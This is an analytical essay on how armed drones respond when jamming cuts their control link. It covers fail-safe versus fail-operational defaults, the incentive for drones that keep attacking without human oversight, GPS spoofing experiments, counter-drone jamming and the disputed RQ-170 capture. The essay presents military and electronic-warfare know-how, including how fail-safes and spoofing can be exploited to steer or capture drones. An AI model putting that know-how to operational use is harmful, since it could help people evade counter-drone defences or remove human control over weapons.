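# Jamming, Fail-Safe Defaults and the Incentive to Build Drones That Keep Attacking

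## What does an armed drone do when it is jammed?

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or has a warhead built in. A person on the ground usually watches through the drone's camera and steers it, or approves its strikes, by radio. Many drones also use satellite signals to navigate. An enemy can jam both kinds of signal by drowning them in noise so that the receiver can no longer use them. Jamming is a form of electronic warfare, which also includes related methods of interference and the defences against them.

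Designers have to decide in advance what a drone is programmed to do when its signals fail. This action is called the drone's default. It can end the attack or continue it, and the choice affects how easily an enemy can stop the drone and what the drone may hit.

### The signals a drone depends on

A remotely piloted drone receives its operator's commands over a radio uplink and sends back video and data on its condition over a downlink. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, counts the failure of either one as a lost link, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures*. When the uplink fails, the operator may still see the video but can no longer steer the drone, approve a strike or call one off. When only the video fails, commands still get through, but the operator can't see where to aim. For a weapon the uplink matters most, so from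 here on "lost link" means that the drone no longer receives its operator's commands.

Some flight software responds automatically when the control link fails but not when the video fails. Betaflight is free software that runs many small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles. Under Betaflight's *GPS Rescue 4.5*, the drone can fly home by itself if the control link fails, but the pilot has to flip a switch to bring it back if the video fails. The DJI FPV, made by the Chinese company DJI, responds to either failure by hovering and then flying home after 3.5 seconds, according to DJI Paladin, an administrator on the company's forum.

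The third signal is satellite navigation, such as GPS, which gives the drone its position. Without it, a drone can usually stay level using its onboard motion sensors, but it drifts and may be unable to fly to a chosen point. DJI drones land by default after more than 20 seconds with fewer than six satellites in view, according to SPH Engineering's *Failsafe actions*, a manual for flight-planning software. After the same 20 seconds, a fixed-wing aircraft running the free autopilot ArduPilot instead switches to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and time, and flies on that way until the signal returns, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*.

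### Jamming and spoofing

A jammer interferes with receivers, so its noise has to reach the drone to cut the uplink, or the operator's ground station to cut the downlink. Distance matters because in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a jammer and an operator's transmitter have equal power and similar antennas, and the drone is 5 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer, the noise reaches the drone 25 times as strong as the commands. The link may still hold, since good radio links tolerate a lot of noise, but the ratio gets worse as the drone leaves its operator and nears a defended target. Satellite navigation is even easier to disrupt, because the satellites orbit some 20,000 km up and their signals are very faint on arrival.

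Spoofing means sending a false signal, usually a satellite navigation signal, that the receiver accepts as real. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, lists jamming and spoofing separately among the causes of weapon failure. An autopilot can react when jamming leaves it without a position, but a spoofed receiver still supplies a position, though a wrong one, so the fail-safe default may never start. The drone can then return to the wrong place, or attack the wrong place, while every indicator looks normal.

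Autopilots can catch some of this by comparing sensors. PX4, another free autopilot, can compare the positions from two satellite receivers on the same aircraft. With the default thresholds in *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, PX4 reports a fault in flight when the two positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically for two seconds. By default it only gives a warning, but users can set it to return or land instead. A false signal that shifted both positions by the same amount would pass this check.

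### From lost signal to default

When a small drone's uplink fades as it flies into a jammed area, commands arrive with gaps and then stop. The receiver has to report this to the autopilot. According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, some cheap receivers instead keep repeating the last commands that arrived, so the autopilot has no sign that the pilot has lost control. A properly configured receiver either goes silent or sends a value outside the normal range.

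A timer then runs, so that a momentary dropout does not end the flight. On PX4, the drone keeps following the last position of the pilot's sticks until the timer expires, so PX4's developers want the delay kept short. DJI Wanda, another forum administrator, quoted to a customer a DJI manual that sets the limit at three seconds.

Many autopilots wait before taking drastic action. PX4 normally makes the drone hover or circle for a set time so the operator can notice the problem and step in. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software uses two timers. When the first runs out, the aircraft circles, partly because turning may help its antenna regain the signal. When the second runs out, it flies back to its launch point.

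The pilot does not always regain control when the link returns. ArduPilot's fixed-wing aircraft resumes its earlier flight mode only if the signal returns before the second stage begins. ArduPilot's multi-rotor drones stay in the failsafe mode until the pilot moves the mode switch. On Betaflight, the pilot has to push the sticks more than 30% from centre to regain control. A drone that crosses a narrow jammed strip may therefore still be heading home after the jamming has ended.

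This sequence does not determine whether an enemy caused the loss of signal. The triggers in ArduPilot's documentation are ordinary mishaps: the pilot turns off the transmitter, the drone flies out of range, the receiver loses power, or a wire breaks. Jamming also stops valid commands from arriving. Unless designers add a way to recognise jamming, a drone built to keep attacking when jammed will also attack when it flies behind a hill or the operator's battery dies.

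### The possible defaults

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault brings it to a harmless state, and fail-operational if it keeps doing its job after the fault. For an armed drone, that job is the attack, so a fail-safe default stops the attack and a fail-operational default continues it without the operator.

| Default | What the drone does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Flies to a stored point, usually where it took off, and lands | Fail-safe |
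| Circle and wait | Stays in the area in case the link returns | Fail-safe while it lasts; something else must follow |
| Land | Descends under control where it is | Fail-safe |
| Fall | Stops its motors and drops | Fail-safe |
| Disarm or self-destruct | Makes the warhead inert, or explodes away from any target | Fail-safe |
| Continue to a pre-selected target | Attacks the target or group of targets that a person chose before the link failed | Fail-operational |
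| Search for a new target | Looks for something that fits a stored description and attacks it | Fail-operational |

"Safe" here means that the attack stops, not that people under the drone are safe. By default, a drone running Betaflight stops its motors after 1.5 seconds without a signal and falls. The hobby writer Oscar Liang argues in *What's Failsafe and How to Setup on FPV Drone* that this is often safer than leaving an uncontrolled drone in the air, where it may fly away or hurt someone with its propellers. The risks are different when the drone carries explosives. In hobby and civil manuals, "disarm" means stopping the motors and has nothing to do with a warhead.

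A drone's default response to jamming is often an adjustable setting. PX4 users can choose no action, holding, returning, landing, stopping the motors or shutting down the flight controls, which can release a parachute. DJI lets app developers choose between hovering, landing and returning home. Continuing the mission is also an ordinary option on civil drones. ArduPilot has a setting that makes a drone on a pre-planned route ignore the loss of its radio link, and DJI's *Control Authority* describes an override that lets a drone's onboard computer continue its mission instead of the usual return and landing. The makers wrote these options for jobs such as surveying a field. On an armed drone, an equivalent setting would continue the attack, so two identical airframes could behave in opposite ways if their settings differed.

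A jammed drone can also be unable to carry out its default. Returning home requires a known position, and a jammer that blocks the command link may block satellite navigation too. ArduPilot's multi-rotor software then lands the drone instead of bringing it back. PX4 tries to return, lands if it cannot, and descends if it has no usable estimate of position. A Betaflight drone that took off without a valid home point stops its motors and crashes. So a drone set to return home may well come down inside the jammed area, possibly on the enemy's side of the line.

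Civil aviation highly values a predictable response. In its glossary, which PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)* reprints, the FAA expects an aircraft that loses its link to perform a "predictable or planned maneuver" so that its owner can recover it and air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that this is harder when manufacturers use different procedures. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) gave controllers their own procedures for lost links.

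### Reusable and one-way drones

Returning home makes good sense for a reusable aircraft. A drone that carries cameras, or that drops bombs and flies back, may cost far more than what it uses up on one flight. If jamming sends it home, the owner loses that mission but can send the aircraft out again by another route or at another time.

A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target, so returning saves little, and it brings a live warhead back towards the people who launched it. Many such drones also have no means of landing. PX4 can start a return when the remaining flight time drops to the time needed to get back, which in still air and at constant speed happens halfway through the drone's endurance. A reusable drone has to turn around at that point, but a one-way drone can fly almost twice as far, and once it passes the halfway point it can no longer get home.

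The same type of airframe can be used as a reusable or a one-way drone. A small quadcopter can drop a grenade and come back, or it can carry a charge into a vehicle and never return. A quadcopter sent on a one-way attack may still be able to fly home, but somebody then has to approach it and make the charge safe. For most one-way drones, the realistic options are to come down without exploding, explode somewhere harmless, or continue the attack.

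### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

US policy puts the two fail-operational defaults in different categories. The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. These definitions date from 2023, and in 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive that contains them, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

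Whether a jammed drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selected the target, not on whether the radio link works. If an operator marks a particular tank, the link fails, and onboard steering (terminal guidance) takes the drone the rest of the way, the weapon is semi-autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target in this way after losing their data connection, according to Just Security. If the jammed drone instead searches an area for anything that looks like a tank, it is autonomous, because a specific target group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class or model of tank. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, as an autonomous weapon of this sort. The idea dates back at least to the Israeli Harpy of the early 1990s, which finds and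 attacks radar transmitters by itself.

A default can therefore make a weapon autonomous in mid-flight. The operator picks every target until jamming cuts the link, and then the software takes over that choice, so the department's approval rules for autonomous weapons also cover weapons that have both modes. Jamming can also remove human supervision from what the department calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves while a person can step in and stop them. This happens if the radio link is that person's only connection to the weapon.

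The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. The semi-autonomous category includes missiles and other munitions that find their target only after launch, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker, the sensor that homes in on the target, switches on. A spoofed drone could switch on its seeker in the wrong place, with other vehicles in view. Delay also makes the boundary less clear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one as members of the group that a commander approved.

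The department calls it an unintended engagement when a drone strikes people or objects that its commanders and operators did not mean to target. The term also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Weapons in either category can cause an unintended engagement.

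## Why would a predictable fail-safe push designers towards drones that keep attacking?

If a drone always abandons its attack when its link fails, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link instead of shooting it down. This gives designers a reason to make the drone keep attacking after it loses the link, even though nobody can then call it off.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

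1. People steer an armed drone, or approve its strikes, over a radio link.
2. An enemy can cut that link by jamming, at a cost smaller than the damage the drone would otherwise do.
3. When the link fails, the drone stops its attack.
4. The enemy knows this or can guess it.
5. It follows that the enemy can defeat the drone by jamming alone, and has good reason to do so.
6. A drone that carried on would still hit some of its targets, and those hits would be worth more to its owner than its wrong strikes would cost.
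7. Conclusion: a designer who wants the drone to be useful in war has a reason to give it a fail-operational default.

Many writers skip most of these steps and argue more broadly that armed forces will want weapons that work without radio links because the links are vulnerable. The narrow claim is that a known fail-safe is itself a weakness, because an enemy can end the mission by jamming the signal. The two problems have different remedies. A better radio may fix a vulnerable link, while a designer can address a known fail-safe just by changing a setting.

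### Vulnerable links as a reason for autonomy

The broad claim dates back to at least 2009, when Sparrow's *Predators or Plowshares?* called the satellite links behind remotely piloted aircraft an "obvious weak point" and argued that systems able to work without them have a clear military advantage. Sparrow described the links as a predictable target for the enemy, but did not discuss what a drone does after losing one. A philosopher who wanted arms control, he mentioned the links to explain why he doubted military promises that robots would never make the decision to kill. His later *Robots and Respect* puts communications first among three pressures towards weapons that kill autonomously.

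Thurnher (2012), a US Army lawyer, started from a similar premise but reached the opposite recommendation. *No One at the Controls* urged the United States to commit fully to autonomous targeting because human crews are expensive, future battles may move too fast for them, and enemies are getting better at jamming and cyberattack. Thurnher also wanted commanders to be able to shut down or recall the weapons immediately. The weapons would ask for guidance before a strike likely to cause too much civilian harm, but jamming cuts the link that both safeguards need.

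Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, oppose autonomous weapons but list resistance to disruption and hijacking among the benefits that supporters see in them. They rate speed as much more important, because signal travel time and human reaction time delay a remotely controlled weapon. If they are right, much of the pressure for autonomy would remain even if radio links could not be jammed.

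The war in Ukraine has made the broad claim more common. In December 2024, Swope argued in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* that soldiers cut off from their commanders can still fight and win, while remotely operated machines stop working. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes giving drones a machine version of commander's intent, the statement of purpose that guides soldiers when orders can't reach them. The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes jamming as a reason to build drones that can strike after losing their signal. But it also describes radios that hop between frequencies and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, both of which keep a person in control.

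Vulnerable links don't have to lead to autonomy. In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel and former electronic warfare officer, agreed that an enemy can attack the links, but he thought computers were far too limited to replace the pilot. He concluded that fighters should keep their crews.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, replied within days in War on the Rocks with *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*. He argued that a drone can handle most of the flying itself and use a low-bandwidth, jam-resistant link only for decisions that need a person. Such a link is easier to protect because the transmitter can put more energy into each bit. His example was a 12-kilobyte still from a strike aircraft's video, which is clear enough to tell one vehicle from another.

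The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned for a link of this kind. It told the developers of CODE, software for groups of drones working under interference, to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, according to C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018). At that rate, a 12-kilobyte picture takes about two seconds to arrive. Scharre's 2015 article gave a figure of two pictures a second over a slightly faster link, but that is more than three times what the link could carry. One picture every two seconds could be enough for approving a strike on a parked missile launcher, but not for steering a small drone into a moving car.

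### The fail-safe as a weakness in itself

The narrow claim, that attackers can exploit a predictable fail-safe, has a separate history in security engineering. Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, wrote that automatic responses to faults give attackers "yet another attack surface". If a drone hovers whenever its link drops, an attacker can jam the link to hold it still, then shoot it down or capture it. Behzadan thought a military drone with a self-destruct mechanism could be worse off, because an attacker might trigger the mechanism by feeding the drone's sensors false data that indicated a capture. He cited earlier work on manipulating fault detection, so the idea probably did not start with him.

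*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) applies the same reasoning to theft. An attacker blocks the link, waits for the drone to hover and land, and takes the payload or the whole aircraft.

Engineers have since designed counter-drone systems around this weakness. *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target With Multiple Agents* (2023) describes a team of drones that track an intruder by radar and jam it. The design assumes that uninterrupted jamming will trigger the intruder's fail-safe and end its mission. The researchers had confirmed in an earlier experiment that jamming can make a drone land, but they based the assumption on off-the-shelf consumer models, whose settings an army can often change.

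These three papers are about capturing, stealing or stopping drones. Another Modern War Institute article applies the point to weapons. It proposes that a weapon should lose some of its permissions when its information gets worse, then raises the objection that an enemy who knows this "will jam continuously and create sanctuary". The article answers that the enemy is attacking sensors, navigation and communications anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat the jamming but only lets the weapon attack on worse information.

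*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) contains both halves of the narrow claim, but in different chapters. In one chapter, Scharre warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a weapon's predictable behaviour. He mainly fears that an enemy could turn autonomous weapons against the side using them. In a later chapter, he says that jamming may push armed forces towards weapons that "fail deadly", meaning they keep choosing and attacking targets after losing contact.

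Scharre applies the term "fail-safe" to a vehicle that, after losing contact, still attacks targets that people approved in advance, as a cruise missile does. Most engineers would call that fail-operational. His middle category, "fail-dangerous", also allows limited force in self-defence, and only a "fail-deadly" vehicle may attack targets that nobody approved. The argument gives designers a reason to let a jammed drone finish a strike that someone ordered, but they would need a further reason to let it look for new targets, for example that the original ones tend to move. Scharre doubted that armed forces needed autonomous weapons for offensive missions in contested areas.

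### An illustration with 100 drones

An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose an army sends 100 one-way drones against an enemy. Without jamming, 50 of them hit valid targets, and each hit is worth V to the owner and is an equal loss to the enemy. Under jamming, a fleet that returns home hits nothing. A fleet that continues hits 30 valid targets and 5 wrong ones, and the owner loses L for each wrong hit. Jamming also causes the enemy some loss, and the enemy jams only if doing so lowers its total loss.

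| Cost of jamming | Default | Enemy's loss without jamming | Enemy's loss with jamming | Enemy's choice | Owner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30V | Return home | 50V | 30V | Jam | 0 |
| 30V | Continue | 50V | 60V | Don't jam | 50V |
| 10V | Return home | 50V | 10V | Jam | 0 |
| 10V | Continue | 50V | 40V | Jam | 30V − 5L |

When jamming costs 30V, the enemy is better off jamming the returning fleet, because it then loses 30V instead of 50V. If it jammed the continuing fleet, it would lose 60V, 30V for the jamming plus 30V from the drones that still got through, so it is better off leaving the link alone. The owner then gets all 50 hits, and people still supervise the drones because the default that allows attacks without them has deterred the jamming.

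When jamming costs only 10V, the enemy jams both fleets. The returning fleet then scores zero, and the continuing fleet scores 30V − 5L, which is positive only if L is below 6V. An owner who thinks a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a valid hit is good (L = 10V) should therefore choose drones that return, even though the enemy can then stop every raid by jamming.

The enemy jams the returning fleet whenever jamming costs less than 50V, and the continuing fleet only when it costs less than 20V. So a continuing default prevents jamming only if the cost lies between 20V and 50V, which gives designers an incentive to choose it but doesn't settle whether they should. Below 20V the enemy jams either fleet, and the choice depends on how much weight the owner gives to wrong strikes.

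The result also depends on simplifications, such as ignoring links that drones lose by accident rather than through jamming. If 10 of the 100 drones lost their links this way and then performed as well as jammed drones do, the continuing fleet would make one wrong strike every two raids even if the enemy never jammed.

The example also gives no value to drones that return. If each recovered drone saves its owner R, a jammed fleet that returns intact is worth 100R, and continuing is better only when L is below 6V − 20R. If R is a tenth of V, the threshold falls from 6V to 4V. If R is 0.3V or more, returning is always at least as good. The case for continuing is therefore much stronger for cheap one-way drones than for expensive reusable ones.

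### The price of a wrong strike

In the example, 5 of the 35 strikes under jamming are wrong, or one in seven. Scharre reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries attacked 11 times, and two of those attacks hit friendly aircraft. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. The Patriots had human operators, so their record doesn't show how often a jammed drone would err, but it suggests that an army may refuse to accept an error rate close to the one in the example.

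The average also doesn't show how wrong strikes are spread across raids. An average of five per raid could mean five every time, or 50 in one raid out of ten and none in the rest. An owner might accept the first but refuse to risk the second. Scharre points out that identical weapons share the same software flaws, so many can fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake together. A one-way drone can at least make only one wrong strike, while a larger aircraft could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

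A working link can let a crew stop a mistaken strike. Pietrucha describes an American F-15E crew that was steering a bomb by video towards a reported radar site in Serbia in April 1999. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw that the bomb was heading for a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. If the Serbs had jammed the link and the bomb had continued to its approved coordinates, it would probably have hit the church. Two weeks later Pietrucha led a mission on which the crews of four aircraft saw that they were aiming at another church and ditched their weapons. In both cases people had chosen the target in advance, so approval before launch would not have prevented the mistake.

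Wrong strikes can also change the enemy's decision. Suppose some of them hit the owner's own troops or give the enemy useful propaganda, so that each is worth W to the enemy. When jamming costs 30V, the enemy's total loss from jamming the continuing fleet becomes 60V − 5W. Once W is above 2V, this is less than the 50V it loses by not jamming, so the enemy jams after all, partly to cause wrong strikes. If the wrong strikes mostly kill the enemy's own civilians, the enemy may be less willing to jam, though few owners would want to rely on that.

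Altmann and Sauer note that the risk of weapons killing their own side gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved in decisions to fire. Designers therefore face pressure to keep people involved as well as pressure to build drones that can complete a mission despite jamming.

### What jamming costs the enemy

Jamming requires much more from the enemy than buying a transmitter, partly because jammers have limited range. Suppose a drone's radio still works when the noise is 100 times as strong as the commands. A jammer no more powerful than the operator's transmitter then has to be ten times closer to the drone than the operator is. If the operator is 10 km away, the jammer cuts the link only within 1 km. Extending that to 2 km takes four times the power.

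A jammer therefore protects a limited area, so an enemy with many targets to defend needs many jammers. If all 50 hits in the example would fall on one base, a jammer that costs 10V per raid is well worth using against a returning fleet. If the drones spread out over ten bases, with five hits expected at each, a jammer at any one base costs 10V and prevents 5V of damage. But the drones have to approach their targets eventually, so the enemy can put its jammers at the most valuable ones and wait.

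A jammer also gives away its position because it has to transmit a strong signal. Swope writes that Ukrainian forces seem to be attacking Russian electronic warfare equipment with munitions that home in on jamming signals. The Harpy homes in on radars and, according to Scharre, can search for more than two and a half hours, while the American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes. An enemy that jams continuously gives such weapons a lot of time to find the transmitter. If a jammer is worth 40V and the enemy has a one in four chance of losing it in each raid, that risk adds 10V to the cost of jamming. A cost of 10V then rises to 20V, at which point jamming the continuing fleet is no longer worthwhile.

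The noise can also disrupt the enemy's own radios, drones and satellite navigation, which is a good reason not to jam everything all the time. But Swope predicts that autonomous weapons will make Russia and China more willing to jam, because they will no longer need the radio spectrum for fighting on the battlefield. He gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible, and it undermines the most hopeful result in the example. If the enemy's own drones can work without a link, the cost of jamming might fall from 30V to 10V, and the enemy would then jam a continuing fleet that it used to leave alone. If both sides switched to drones that continue when jammed, each would have less to lose by jamming the other, and operators on both sides would lose contact with their drones more often.

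### Does the enemy need to know the default?

The original argument depends on the enemy knowing that a jammed drone will abandon its attack. That is a reasonable assumption for consumer drones, because their makers publish the default settings. For military drones, or consumer drones with altered settings, the enemy may have to guess.

Secrecy gives a returning fleet only limited protection. Suppose jamming costs 30V and the enemy thinks the drones will continue with probability q. If it jams, it expects to lose 30V + 30qV, which is less than the 50V it would lose by not jamming whenever q is below two thirds. An enemy that thinks the drones are equally likely to continue or return expects to lose 45V by jamming, so it jams. To prevent this, the fleet's owner would have to convince the enemy that the drones will probably keep attacking. If jamming costs only 10V, the enemy jams whatever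 it believes.

A continuing fleet has the reverse problem. If the enemy mistakes it for a returning fleet and jams it, the owner gets 30 valid hits and 5 wrong ones instead of 50 supervised hits. To discourage jamming, the owner needs the enemy to know what the drones will do, so predictability is an advantage here. In a long war the enemy would probably find out anyway, by watching jammed drones or examining crashed ones.

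This suggests that the main weakness of a fail-safe drone is that it stops attacking, and that its predictability matters less. If a drone were programmed to fly home, land or fall at random, no enemy could predict which it would do, but jamming would still save the target every time. Jamming may achieve little against a drone that always flies on to an approved target, even though its behaviour is completely predictable.

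Predictability gives the enemy some extra opportunities. If a gunner knows a jammed drone will hover, he can be ready to shoot it. If soldiers know it will land, they can wait to capture it, and if it always flies straight home, they may be able to follow it to the people who launched it. A designer could remove some of these opportunities by varying the drone's response, without letting it attack.

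Letting the drone attack would also give the enemy new ways to exploit it. A drone that continues to fixed coordinates is open to spoofing. If it instead looks for objects that match a stored description, an enemy who works out the description can set up decoys, or jam the drone when its owner's vehicles are the nearest match.

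## Has jamming alone defeated drones in practice?

Jamming has stopped large numbers of drones, but it is harder to show that their fail-safe defaults were to blame. Many would have missed whatever they were programmed to do after losing contact with their operator or track of their position. An enemy might use jamming to stop an attack, steer or capture the drone, follow it back to its operator, or waste its flight time. In each case, the default is to blame only if a drone with a different default would have done better.

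### Stopping the attack

Jamming has most clearly stopped attacks by the small FPV drones used in Ukraine. Cutting a drone's link to its operator makes it ineffective because nobody can guide it through the last part of its flight, according to an article from the Modern War Institute.

The default response to a lost link hardly affects whether a manually steered FPV drone hits its target. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from a truck, it needs another 12 seconds to reach the truck's position. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second will have moved 120 metres by then. Even if the truck is parked, a sideways drift of 2 metres per second would take the drone 24 metres off course. The truck will probably survive whether the drone lands, falls or flies on. Flying on would help the attack only if the drone could also steer itself, as some newer models can.

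Neither army publishes a regular count of the small drones it loses to jamming, and pilots often can't tell jamming from an ordinary fault. Success rates are also hard to compare. If 100 drones take off, 40 hit something and 10 destroy what they hit, a unit could report a success rate of 40% or 10%, and neither figure shows how many of the other 60 were lost to jamming.

Jamming has not driven drones off the battlefield. The same article reports that drones account for two-thirds of Russia's daily losses. That share covers all drones, including some that jamming doesn't affect, such as those controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so it doesn't measure how often radio-controlled drones succeed.

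### Jammers that rely on the default

Companies that sell counter-drone jammers rely on drones' fail-safe defaults. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Tractor Beam* that jamming forces drones to hover or land, citing the websites of two suppliers, Battelle and DroneShield. Most of the advanced counter-drone products they looked at combined a jammer with a drone-detection system. A country in the Middle East had already bought 70 units of one product, the DroneGun Tactical.

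When a defender jams the control link of a consumer drone with factory settings, the drone's fail-safe default decides the outcome. If the same drone ignored the loss of its link and followed a stored route, jamming the link alone would not stop it, and the defender would also have to disrupt its navigation.

Noh and colleagues thought jammers were a poor defence against terrorists because a drone that hovers or lands when jammed stays inside the area the defender wants to protect, along with any explosives it carries. They also expected attackers to fly on autopilot to get past radio jamming. A jammer marketed as forcing a controlled landing therefore works best against careless hobbyists, who have no reason to change their drones' fail-safe settings.

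### The American drone that came down in Iran

The best-known claim that an enemy exploited a drone's default concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth reconnaissance aircraft. Operators lost contact with one on 29 November 2011, during a CIA mission. On 4 December Iran announced that it had the aircraft, and its military at first said it had shot the drone down, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2011).

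*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, published soon afterwards in The Christian Science Monitor, gave a different account. An unnamed engineer working on the captured aircraft said that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications to force it onto autopilot, and that "this is where the bird loses its brain". He said they then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran when its autopilot calculated that it was at its base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

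If this is true, the default mattered a great deal, because jamming made the drone start a return flight that had a known destination and ended in a landing. False positions could also have misled a drone that continued its surveillance flight, but it would have had no reason to land, so Iran would have been less likely to capture it intact. Even on this account, jamming alone did not bring the drone down, since with accurate navigation it would have flown home.

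American officials disputed Iran's story, telling Dawn that the RQ-170 was programmed to return to base after losing its link, so its failure to return suggested a serious malfunction. That is a good argument against jamming alone, but a weak one against the engineer's account, in which the drone tried to return and went to the wrong place. The officials also said that Iran was unlikely to have jammed the controls, which were encrypted and came by direct satellite link. Encryption does not prevent jamming, because noise drowns out an encrypted signal as easily as an open one. The satellite link is a better objection, because an antenna pointed at the sky picks up less noise from the ground.

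The navigation signals are a bigger problem for the engineer's account. The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS, which is extremely hard to fake. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" for this reason. It also mentioned other experts' suggestion that if the drone's designers had let it fall back on civilian GPS, Iran might have jammed the military signals and faked the civilian ones. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "certainly possible" to send a drone off course by manipulating its GPS.

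The American explanation has gaps too. Officials said the probable cause was a navigation system failure, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). A later CIA review focused on one of the drone's three main data streams, according to an Iran Times account of a Fox News report. Investigators thought this stream had begun sending false information to the operator, who may have landed the aircraft in Iran without knowing where it was. A congressional official said the review had ruled out Iranian interference, but a former intelligence official said the investigators could not reproduce the fault. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, said without giving details that the Air Force knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*.

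The timing slightly favours a malfunction. If Iranian specialists had steered the drone to a chosen landing site, they would have had it within hours, yet Iran announced the capture five days after the Americans lost contact. Iran Times concluded that nobody had found the wreck for several days, though Iran may have kept quiet while it examined the drone. Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, and neither published its evidence. A malfunction still looks more likely, because the engineer's version requires Iran to have defeated both a satellite link and a military navigation receiver.

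### Steering civilian drones with false signals

Civilian satellite signals carry no encryption, and the RQ-170 case led researchers to test how easily an attacker could exploit this. In June 2012 Shepard and colleagues ran a test on a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone of a kind police use, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering on autopilot about 620 metres from their transmitter. In this and other tests they gained short-term control of its movement in all three dimensions, and they forced it downwards in the last three demonstrations. The tests were the first to show that an attacker could commandeer a civilian drone in flight with false satellite signals, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012).

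The team did not need to trigger a lost-link default, because the drone was already relying on satellite navigation. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control. The researchers concluded that it is fairly easy to crash a drone with false signals but hard to control it precisely. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues also examined the obstacles to taking over a drone completely without crashing it.

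In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) worked out the conditions an attacker must meet to capture a drone with false signals, and how much control the attacker has afterwards. Noh and colleagues objected that the paper's model of a drone was too simple. Real consumer drones switch to a fail-safe mode when their satellite navigation goes wrong, which can defeat an attempt to steer them.

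Noh's team therefore studied the navigation fail-safes of four popular models: the DJI Phantom 3 Standard, the DJI Phantom 4, the Parrot Bebop 2 and the 3DR Solo. In field experiments and simulations, they could send all four in any direction they chose. The directional error was below 3 degrees for the Phantom 4 and below 20 degrees for the Phantom 3. At those limits, after a kilometre, the Phantom 4 would be about 50 metres off the intended line and the Phantom 3 about 340 metres.

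The fail-safes helped the attacker on some models and hindered the attacker on others. The two DJI drones hovered without satellite navigation after losing the signal, then resumed using it as soon as a signal returned, even a false one. The Solo did not leave its fail-safe mode automatically, so false signals had no further effect once the mode had started. This prevented an attacker from steering the drone, but it also stopped the drone from continuing its flight. A designer worried about capture may therefore want a fail-safe that is slow to accept a returning signal, while one worried about jamming may want a quick recovery.

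These experiments used false signals, and all the drones were flying by satellite navigation. Their results don't apply to an FPV drone whose pilot steers by video alone, because false positions would not change where the pilot sends it.

Ukraine appears to have steered some Russian drones in combat. According to United24 Media, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported in December 2024 that Ukrainian forces could make Russia's Shahed attack drones land or divert them into Russian or Belarusian airspace. Later figures suggest that such diversions were not regular. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) recorded no drones returning to Russia or Belarus among the 7,974 that Russia launched between 1 March and 12 May 2025.

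### Following a drone home

An enemy can follow a jammed drone to its operator only if the drone is set to return when jammed, so jamming alone would not expose the operator. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an enemy finding an operator this way.

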